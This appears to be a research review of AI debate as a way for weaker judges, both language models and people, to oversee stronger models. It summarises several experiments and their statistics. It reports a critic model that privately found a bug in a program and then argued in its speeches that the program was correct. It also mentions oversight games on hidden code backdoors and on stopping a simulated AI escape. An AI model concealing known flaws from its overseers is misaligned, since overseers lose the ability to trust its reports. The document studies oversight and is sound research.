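An experiment published in April 2026 replaced the quote tool with a model that answers questions about the hidden text. The experimenter had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their political systems, histories and unresolved problems. The worlds were new, so no judge could have memorised them.

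The experiment had 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. A judge had to combine several facts to answer them, and they were meant to leave some uncertainty. One question was whether a trade blockade strengthened or weakened the blockaded country compared with its rival. The correct answer was that the blockade strengthened the country, because it forced the country to develop iron smelting while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that the blockade weakened the country, because the country lost access to tin and had to develop a costly substitute while the rival kept control of the mountain passes.

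Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read the description of the world and then debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge saw the description, but each could send a limited number of assertions from the debate to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model. The oracle returned "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" if it did neither.

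The experimenter generated three debates per question and had both judges decide each one with 0, 1, 2 and 5 checks. The table shows the share of debates won by the advocate for the wrong answer, so lower is better.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | no result |

Every figure except the one for 20 checks comes from 318 debates. Both judges made more mistakes with one to five checks than with none. The evidence is clearer for the 70B judge, which got 6 debates wrong with no checks and 28 with one. The 8B judge got 59 wrong with no checks and about nine more with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Its increase with two checks is less likely to be chance.

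The experimenter read the transcripts of debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. Two problems accounted for most of these reversals.

The oracle sometimes wrongly rejected a true or roughly true statement by the advocate for the correct answer, and the judge then stopped trusting that advocate. This happened in about 60% of the 70B judge's reversals. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text mentions the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". Because the judge had asked about the payment and the lack of dispute in one question, this answer made the payment itself look false.

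About 80% of the 8B judge's reversals had a different cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the advocate for the wrong answer, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the answer itself. A confirmation should change the judge's mind only as far as it is more likely under one answer than under the other:

New odds of A = old odds of A × P(confirmation if A is correct) / P(confirmation if B is correct)

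Suppose the judge in the blockade debate checks whether the rival kept control of the passes. A "yes" is about equally likely whether the blockade strengthened or weakened the other country, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the answer should hardly affect the judge's decision. A verified quote can be just as uninformative. The captain's recall order, for example, is in the story whichever explanation of why he turned back is correct.

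Some of these failures are more likely than others to appear elsewhere. The experimenter sees the oracle's false rejections more as a design problem than a deep weakness of debate, and a more careful oracle might avoid many of them. An exact string match doesn't make this kind of mistake, but a judge can't use it to confirm that a text never mentions something. Misplaced trust in irrelevant facts seems harder to prevent through better design. It was less common in the stronger judge, but people are prone to it too.

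The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence that thorough checking removes the harm. If the judge's true error rate had stayed at 1.9%, it would still judge 39 debates without a mistake nearly half the time. Even at the 5.3% rate measured with five checks, it would do so about 12% of the time. The 8B judge has no corresponding figure because it filled its context window (the text a model can process at once) when it tried to ask many questions.

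The experimenter reported no question-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the debates helped. The 70B judge chose correctly 98.1% of the time without checking anything, far above the 76% that GPT-4-Turbo achieved on QuALITY. Its advocates may have been poor at defending wrong answers, or the wording of the options may have revealed which were correct. There was also no full-text baseline, even though the descriptions were only about a page long and the experimenter could have given them to the judge.

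The two judges read the same transcripts and neither had the text, yet without any checks the 8B judge was wrong almost ten times as often as the other judge. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves. Without a question-only baseline for each judge, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from how well they weigh arguments and how much from how well they guess from the options.

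## Pairing a weaker judge with a stronger model

Khan and colleagues turned to stories hidden from the judge only after experiments with equal information had failed. In those experiments, GPT-4 argued for both answers to questions that the judge could read in full. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge did worse than the best of several ways of asking GPT-4 directly. When the judge was Claude 2, a less capable model, debate did not improve on Claude 2's own answers to questions such as those in MMLU.

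Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, later explained in a forum comment why GPT-4 gained so little from judging debates between its own copies. The transcript mostly added noise to its decision on tasks it already did well. On tasks it did badly, such as GPQA, where it scored below 40%, the debating copies didn't know enough to make a valid case. Valentine did not treat these failures as strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on these attempts and had not trained any models.

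The failure with Claude 2 matters more, since debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the advocates. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was bad at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models, especially on difficult questions such as those in GPQA.

Valentine proposed that, once GPT-5 came out, GPT-4 should judge debates on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4 alone, with GPT-4 given the same information as the advocates. If debate did not raise GPT-4's accuracy there, he would think less of debate. The choice of tasks matters because a judge can't gain much from advocates that are only slightly better at the task. Carro and colleagues came close to this test in 2026 and found no significant change when GPT-4o judged Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-4o already answered 86% of their questions correctly.

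### Nine question sets and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested weaker judges much more broadly in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and called language models about five million times. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the advocate, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Three of the nine sets had a hidden text. A fourth consisted of college-level questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge because the other models could not process images. In the remaining five, judge and advocates saw exactly the same material:

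| Question set | Subject | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and college exams | One of the other original options, at random |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | One of the other original options, at random |
| GPQA | Very difficult biology, chemistry and physics | One of the other original options, at random |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | A program by Gemini Pro 1.0 that computes the wrong result |
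| PrOntoQA | Logical deduction from stated facts | The correct reasoning with its statements negated |

A random wrong option is often easier to reject than the best distractor, which Khan and colleagues had used. This probably helped the judges when they answered alone and made the wrong answer harder for its advocate to defend.

Debates lasted three rounds. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four versions of each argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debaters and consultants could each write up to 150 words per turn, so a debate gave the judge up to 900 words of argument and a consultancy only 450. Khan and colleagues had avoided this imbalance by giving consultants twice the word limit of debaters.

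On the five sets without a hidden text or images, judges were more accurate after debates than after assigned consultancy. Until then, researchers had seen this advantage only on QuALITY. The longer transcripts might explain part of it, and assigned consultancy is a weak baseline anyway. Comparing debate with the question-only baseline is more informative, and here the results differed from judge to judge:

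| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with question only |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

On the questions with images, the difference between debate and question only was not significant either (p = 0.11).

Only GPT-3.5's result is positive, and it is weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the four comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate helped little or not at all compared with question only.

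Showing the judge worked examples didn't help significantly, and neither did choosing among four arguments instead of using the first one. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either had no significant effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then followed their own reasoning instead of the advocates' better reasoning.

### Accuracy when the advocate is usually right

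On questions that had no hidden text or images, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, where it argued for its own choice, judges mostly agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected its wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Overall accuracy was about the same in both protocols when Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge, but weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

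This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Moving from open consultancy to open debate changes the judge's accuracy by

0.16 × (increase in share of wrong answers rejected) − 0.84 × (increase in share of correct answers rejected)

The judge therefore has to reject 5.25 percentage points more of the wrong answers to make up for each point it loses on the correct ones. If the advocate were right 98% of the time, the judge would have to reject 49 points more. The more capable the advocate, the better a judge who simply agrees does on overall accuracy, even though a supervisor most needs to find the few remaining errors.

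Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a related objection to judging protocols by accuracy. They propose measuring how much better an advocate does by telling the truth:

Agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after hearing an advocate argue for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing an advocate argue for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms, ln p₁ − ln p₂, is about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the advocate argues, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

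Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of this measure on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also created another gap between advocate and judge by giving some advocates a calculator that the judge did not have. Debate scored highest of the protocols they tested, and consultancy scored lower than the judge answering alone. They describe the experiment as a small demonstration. Like a hidden text, a calculator is also an advantage that is easy to remove.

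### Too weak to follow or too strong to need help

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the transcripts. The advocates were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, so we can learn little from its result as a judge about supervising a stronger model. The most relevant judges are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, with a small benefit for one and no clear benefit for the other.

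Only a narrow range of weaker models make useful judges for a stronger model. The judge has to be bad enough at the questions to need help but good enough at assessing arguments to recognise the better case, and models that are worse at answering the questions are usually worse at assessing arguments too. Hiding a text avoids this problem because even an excellent judge of arguments cannot answer questions about a story it has never seen.

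Debate helps only if the judge sides with the correct advocate more often than it would answer correctly alone. On QuALITY, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the correct advocate in about 76% of debates and answered 48% of the questions correctly alone, so debate looked very successful. If it sided with the correct advocate equally often on a test where it already scored 80% alone, debate would appear to do harm. GPT-4 alone already scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks where Khan and colleagues tried debates between copies of it. Part of the contrast between success with hidden texts and failure without them therefore comes from the judge's accuracy without debate.

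The lower end of the range is unclear. In early 2024, Valentine thought a judge had to be about as capable as GPT-4, because his team had had no success with weaker ones. He saw no clear benefit for GPT-3.5 even on hidden stories. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 benefited both with and without a hidden text. The minimum seems to depend on the questions and the procedure as well as on the judge. For instance, in a training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a rebuttal nearly made up for weakening the judge.

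Kenton and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Anyone can explain away a failure of debate by saying the judge was too weak, or too strong to need help. To test debate properly, researchers would have to predict which judges should benefit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a way to do this, based on whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

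### One set of questions with two kinds of gap

Kenton and colleagues ran GPQA both with the expert's explanation hidden from the judge and with no explanation. When nobody had the explanation, Gemini Pro 1.5's only advantages over a weaker judge were greater knowledge and better reasoning.

For example, the question might be which of two compounds a reaction produces. If the advocates have the explanation, the one defending the correct compound can quote the sentence that identifies it, and the software confirms that the quote is genuine. The judge then needs little more than reading comprehension to decide. Without the explanation, the advocate has to work out the reaction and may get it wrong. The software can't confirm anything in the advocate's argument, so the judge has to assess the chemistry.

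| | Explanation hidden from the judge | No explanation for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates' advantage | An expert's reasoning | Better knowledge and reasoning of their own |
| How to remove it | Show the judge the explanation | No simple way |
| Risk that neither advocate knows the answer | Low | High on the hardest questions |
| What the judge can check | Exact quotes, and whether they fit the argument | The argument itself |

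This comparison keeps the subject and difficulty of the questions the same, but the broader contrast between Kenton and colleagues' two groups of tasks does not. On tasks with a hidden text, three of four judges did better after a debate than with the question alone, while on tasks without one, only GPT-3.5 did. But the groups also differed in subject, since the first included stories and encyclopedia articles and the second included mathematics and logic.

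Even with GPQA, removing the expert's explanation can change the size of the gap between advocate and judge as well as its kind. The explanation tells both advocates which answer is correct. Without it, Gemini Pro 1.5 can be no better than the judge at answering a question. If the judge learns nothing from such a debate, the protocol may have failed to convey the advocate's knowledge, or the advocate may have had none to convey. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by looking only at questions that the advocate answers correctly on its own and the judge does not.

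### Why stronger advocates mattered less

To find out how much the advocate's skill mattered, Kenton and colleagues had five advocates argue against each other in one-round debates. Four were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, and the fifth was Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the results.

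On tasks with a hidden text, the stronger models won more often, and the judge was more accurate when they argued. Without a hidden text, the advocates' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. All five advocates found it easier to argue for the correct answer, especially on these tasks, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their skill.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the advocates when a text is hidden. A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let k be the share of questions that a judge decides from its own knowledge, a its accuracy on those questions, and d its accuracy when it relies on the advocates:

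Accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × d

Suppose better advocates raise a judge's accuracy from 55% to 75% on the questions it can't decide itself. A judge who knows nothing about the story needs help with every question, so its overall accuracy rises by the full 20 points. A judge who can decide 80% of the questions itself gains only 4 points. A small gain in overall accuracy can therefore reflect a large gain on the questions where the judge needed help.

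The experiment also had little to do with supervising stronger models, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every advocate it judged. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge and got broadly similar ratings, although Gemma 7B did relatively better. The debates had only one round, so stronger advocates had no chance to refute weaker ones.

### How to measure the gap

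Researchers can compare two models by their accuracy on the experiment's questions, their positions on a public leaderboard, or their Elo ratings. These measures can give conflicting results, and none covers everything that makes an advocate hard to supervise.

Accuracy on the same questions is the most direct measure. Valentine's proposed test also requires it, because it shows whether the stronger model has anything to offer on the task. But averages don't show which questions each model can answer. Suppose the advocate alone gets 84 out of 100 right and the judge alone gets 75. The advocate may know everything the judge knows plus nine more answers, or it may know 20 answers that the judge doesn't, while the judge knows 11 that the advocate doesn't. In the second case the judge could gain a lot from the advocate, but the advocate could also talk the judge out of correct answers. Accuracy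 also doesn't measure persuasive skill.

Carro and colleagues relied on leaderboards, where Claude Opus 4.5 consistently ranked above their judges. They argue that these rankings cover capability more broadly than a single advantage, such as access to a hidden text. But a ranking doesn't show the size of a lead, and leaderboards don't include people, so they can't establish how far an advocate is ahead of a human judge.

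Khan and colleagues ranked their advocates with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. The usual formula, taken from chess, divides the gap by 400, so a side rated 400 points lower should win one time in 11, or about 9%. Kenton and colleagues divided the gap by 500, which raises that figure to about 14%. Readers therefore cannot compare gaps between papers without checking the formula. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, so a rating of 1,200 from one group of models cannot be compared with a rating of 1,200 from another.

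Khan and colleagues' ratings measure how often an advocate persuaded model judges, and they did not carry over well to people. Khan and colleagues had human judges assess debates and consultancies by two advocates rated 139 points apart, a gap at which the stronger should win 69% of the time. The two advocates' results with human judges were very similar. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and language models. An advocate far ahead of a model judge by this measure might have a much smaller lead over a person.

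### Oversight at a gap of 400 points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight works at a given capability gap between overseer and opponent. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They had the models play four games in which an overseer tries to beat an opponent, and gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents.

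Their theory is that skill at a game depends on general ability g in three stages:

- If g is below some minimum g₁, skill stays at its lowest level.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂, further ability makes no difference.

Noughts and crosses is an example of the last stage, because two perfect players always draw, however clever they are. The first stage resembles what Kenton and colleagues suspected of Gemma 7B. On this theory, the same gap between two models can have quite different effects depending on where they are on the scale.

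Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, where nothing was hidden from the judges, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made almost no difference. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ neither the judges' ability nor the debaters' mattered much.

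They consider this promising because stronger debaters did not mislead the judges more. But the judges didn't benefit from stronger debaters either, and debate is supposed to pass the advocates' ability on to the judge. More capable judges may also have done better on TruthfulQA just because they knew more of the answers.

From lines fitted to these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final opponent were 400 points above the first overseer:

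| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin would be right 50% of the time. Debate appears to be by far the safest game, but random play almost never succeeds in the others.

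The estimates also assume nested oversight rather than a single weak judge facing a much stronger advocate. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, with the number of steps chosen to give the best result. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps with a 72% chance each would both succeed only about 52% of the time.

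A gap of 400 points is larger than any that Engels and colleagues observed. Their weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was rated 1103 and their strongest, a version of GPT-4o, was rated 1377, a difference of 274 points. The estimates depend on the lines staying straight beyond that range, and Engels and colleagues assume for this purpose that skill never levels off. They acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings measure general ability imperfectly and may partly reflect what people like in an answer.

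### What the pairing leaves out

The advocates in these experiments were more capable than their judges but not more capable than people. Kenton and colleagues note that their models were far from superhuman in many respects, and that it is uncertain whether people could follow the arguments of a superhuman AI system.

When a weaker model judges a stronger one, both are less capable than the person and the superhuman system they stand in for. Gemma 7B may have failed because it lost track of an argument that an educated person could follow easily. A person supervising a superhuman system would probably fail for other reasons, for example because checking the argument would take years. Debate might therefore help a person even if it doesn't help Gemma 7B, and a method that helps GPT-3.5 follow Gemini Pro 1.5 might be useless for supervising a system more capable than every expert.

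Models also resemble each other in ways that people and models do not, because developers train them on overlapping text. A judge and an advocate may therefore have learned the same mistakes. If the judge and the advocate for the correct answer share a common misconception, neither has much reason to doubt the wrong answer, and the debate could fail even though the advocate is more capable overall. On other questions, the similarity could make debate look more effective than it is, because the advocate explains things in the way the judge finds easiest to follow.

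Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as an advocate than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text written by their own family. The advocate and two of the four judges in the main experiments were Gemini models. This bias should matter less when both debaters are copies of one model, since it favors neither, but it could make a judge more likely to trust a consultant.

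Human debaters arguing before a model judge would not share its training. Valentine reports that GPT-4, given the transcripts of Michael and colleagues' human debates and consultancies, was more accurate on the debates than on the consultancies and agreed with the human judges more often. But the debaters had been writing for people, and Valentine expected that debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try strange strategies to exploit its weaknesses. He would not have been surprised if some had worked. He didn't think this would count much against debate, because models are far more vulnerable to such attacks than people. Still, his expectation suggests that ordinary debates between models understate what a determined opponent could do to a model judge.

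Honesty training is an even greater problem here than with hidden stories, because a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may have nothing in its favour. Khan and colleagues' advocates often conceded or pointed out the errors in such solutions, and changing their instructions did not solve this. Khan and colleagues thought models trained only to be helpful, and not to be honest, would make better debaters on these tasks. Kenton and colleagues also suggested trying such models.

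Concessions by the wrong side make the judge's task easier, so they can't explain why debate failed to beat the question-only baseline for three of Kenton and colleagues' four judges. But they are a serious alternative explanation for positive results, including GPT-3.5's. Sudhir and colleagues note that all such experiments, including their own, assume that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves reasonably like one whose own goal is to deceive.

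## When the stronger model's advantage reaches the judge

Experimenters can let every advocate argue for what it takes to be true instead of asking a model to defend a falsehood. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). In their experiments, a stronger model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution, decides whether to agree, and gives reasons. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

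The critic is free to agree with the proposer, so the judge sometimes hears no opposing case. Elasky and colleagues compared this form of debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

### Five pairs of models

The judge and the advocates saw the same 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. In the puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one, getting every cell right.

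| Problems | Advocate | Judge | Advocate solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
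| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The last column is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and open consultancy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. Each score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a proposer is right 74% of the time and the judge accepts everything. The judge's accuracy is 74%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because its F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. A judge that simply agrees with a capable advocate therefore scores poorly on macro-F1.

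In the three pairs that benefited, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of all cases after consultancy and in 8.3% after debate. For Qwen3.5-35B the share fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, and for Opus 4.5 from 27.7% to 18.5%. None of the three judges rejected more correct solutions. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

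Consultancy helped the judge recognise correct solutions but also made wrong ones more convincing. When the judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the solution, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of cases and wrongly accepted 16.0%. When it also read the proposer's defence, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% but wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%.

The gains don't depend on choosing consultancy as the baseline. Showing the judge the critic's first message as well as the solution raised macro-F1 by 18.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B, 17.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 14.0 for Opus 4.5. When no text was hidden, most of Kenton and colleagues' judges had done no better with debate than when answering alone. Here, a judge that already had all the material still benefited from some of the stronger model's ability. Later rebuttals added almost nothing, and the three judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of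 cases.

Extra text doesn't explain the result either, at least for code. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge and fell by 5.6 points with Qwen3-4B.

### A critic who is a better checker than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

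To test for the critic's advantage, they compared its agree-or-disagree decisions with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than the judge's. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. These two judges had almost nothing to gain from their critics, even though the critics were 9 and 13 points better at solving the problems.

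A more obvious explanation, that models check solutions better than they produce them, is not enough, because this was true of the advocates in all five pairs and two of the pairs still failed. The advocates solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A critic that agreed with every solution would be right exactly as often as the proposer, so a critic needs only a little discernment to score higher.

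Elasky and colleagues also kept the transcripts of the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B itself. Given the solution alone, the larger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one, so the critic had less to add. The advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. After debate, both judges scored about 0.83 or 0.84, so the smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger one without one.

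In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. This is good evidence that the critic's ability carried over to the judge, but it is unclear what the judge contributed, since a supervisor could have used the critic's opinion directly with much the same results.

A separate judge is worth having when the supervisor can't trust the critic, but the experiment hardly tested that case. The instructions for the programming problems described a collaborative review in which the proposer and critic could both win and a critic who rejected a correct program would lose, so no critic had a reason to mislead the judge. The results show that a weaker judge can use a stronger model's sincere opinion, but not that it would detect an attempt to mislead it.

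### A judge who checks the critic

To see whether judges did their own checking, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts with a fixed questionnaire. A judge counted as checking if, for example, it traced the program on an input or tested a rule against the puzzle's examples. The table shows how often judges did this when they reached the correct verdict.

| Advocate and judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's first message | Full debate |
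|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that didn't benefit from debate checked much less once a critic was present, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B's rate of checking fell from 82% to 31%. Each percentage comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and is uncertain by 10 to 13 points, much less than the size of that fall. No person verified the reviewer model's ratings, and it belonged to the same model family as one of the judges it rated near 100%.

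It is harder to tell how much the judge's checking matters by itself, because in three pairs the critic was superior and the judge checked, and in the other two neither was true. A judge who just copied a superior critic would also have improved, so a superior critic might be enough when it is honest.

### Two faulty programs

One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a structure in which every point except the root hangs from exactly one other point. A point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself. Given n points and a target s, the program must build a tree whose sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists.

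The root's branch contains all n points, so its size is n. Each of the other n − 1 points has a size of at least 1. The sum can therefore never be less than

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program rejects a low target only if s < n. With n = 3 and s = 3, the smallest possible sum is 5, so the answer should be "No". The program prints a tree instead, because 3 is not less than 3. It passed only four of ten hidden tests.

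When Qwen3.5-35B judged this program without a critic, it traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. None of the examples has a target between n and 2n − 2, where the program fails. After the debate, the judge derived the 2n − 1 minimum, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, reports that a critic pointed out the minimum and gave a failing case. In the published transcript, however, the critic endorsed the program from beginning to end. In the reasoning before its first speech, it worked out the minimum and found that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2. It then cited an instruction not to change its position and wrote a speech defending the program.

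That reasoning appears in the transcript with the speech, and the proposer mentions the case of n = 2 and s = 2 in its reply, so the other participants could evidently see it. The judge probably learned of the flaw from reasoning that the critic chose to leave out of its case. Without that reasoning, the judge would have read only speeches in favor of a faulty program. One transcript is little evidence about the average gains, but it does show a weakness in the rules, because a critic who commits to a position before finding the flaw then has to argue against its own discovery.

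In another example, the critic did object, and the judge ignored it. The program started with m = 1, doubled m while it was smaller than n, and printed 4 × m. For n = 0 it printed 4 without doubling m, but the correct answer is 1. The critic, a copy of gpt-oss-120B, said the program failed at n = 0, although it wrongly claimed the output would be 0.

gpt-oss-20B could have settled this by following three lines of code. Instead, it drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program contains no such rule. The judge declared the critic mistaken and gave its confidence as 0.99.

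The outcome in both cases depended on whether the judge ran its own check. Qwen3.5-35B used a hint from a critic defending the wrong side to write a test that exposed the flaw, while gpt-oss-20B had the failing input but didn't try it.

### How far the two conditions generalise

Telling the judge to check more carefully is not a reliable remedy. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed their judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example themselves. This led Qwen3.5-35B to invent faults in correct programs. In one case, it claimed that a program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevents that.

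Under simpler instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate barely changed. The benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers consider the smaller figure more reliable. Much of the original gain came from instructions that lowered the baseline score. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse with and without a critic, partly because it produced more verdicts in a format the software could not read. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

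Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. They write in their summary that debate helped once the judge was above some threshold of capability, but they report in the paper that the judge's general ability did not predict where debate would help. On the programming problems, the only judge that benefited was also the best of the three at solving them, so a threshold fits the data as well as the critic's advantage does.

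Elasky and colleagues recommend running a test on a small set of solved problems before using debate to train a model, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible advice for programming, but the test requires known answers. People supervising a system more capable than every expert would have to run it on easier problems and hope that the result carries over to the harder ones.

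Even in programming, a faulty answer key can distort the results. In an earlier experiment on another collection, BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make judges far more likely to accept wrong programs. The researchers traced this to flaws in the problems, such as tests that contradicted the written task, which an automated review found in 57% of them. They also tried mathematics problems marked by the final answer alone, and found models reaching correct answers through steps that made no sense. A critic's valid objection to such a step would be counted as an error because the final answer was correct.

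### People and models before the same advocate

The judges in these five pairs were all language models. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared model judges with people. Their 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes, and each question paired a true statement with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, and nobody had a hidden text. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

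The study included 507 participants in five conditions. The main result comes from the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again by themselves. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one (35% of those who began wrong), and four switched the other way (11% of those who began right).

Another 80 participants took part in assigned consultancy instead. The consultant was persuasive, but people could not tell when it was misleading them. About four in ten changed their minds, whether their first answer was right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

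The improvement after debate is less dramatic than it sounds. A group of 92 people guessing at random could score 57.6% by luck, and this group started unusually low, since participants in the other conditions began at about 50%. In two of those conditions, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller, but it comes from more than 300 people, and the final score is clearly above chance.

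Model judges showed no consistent pattern:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
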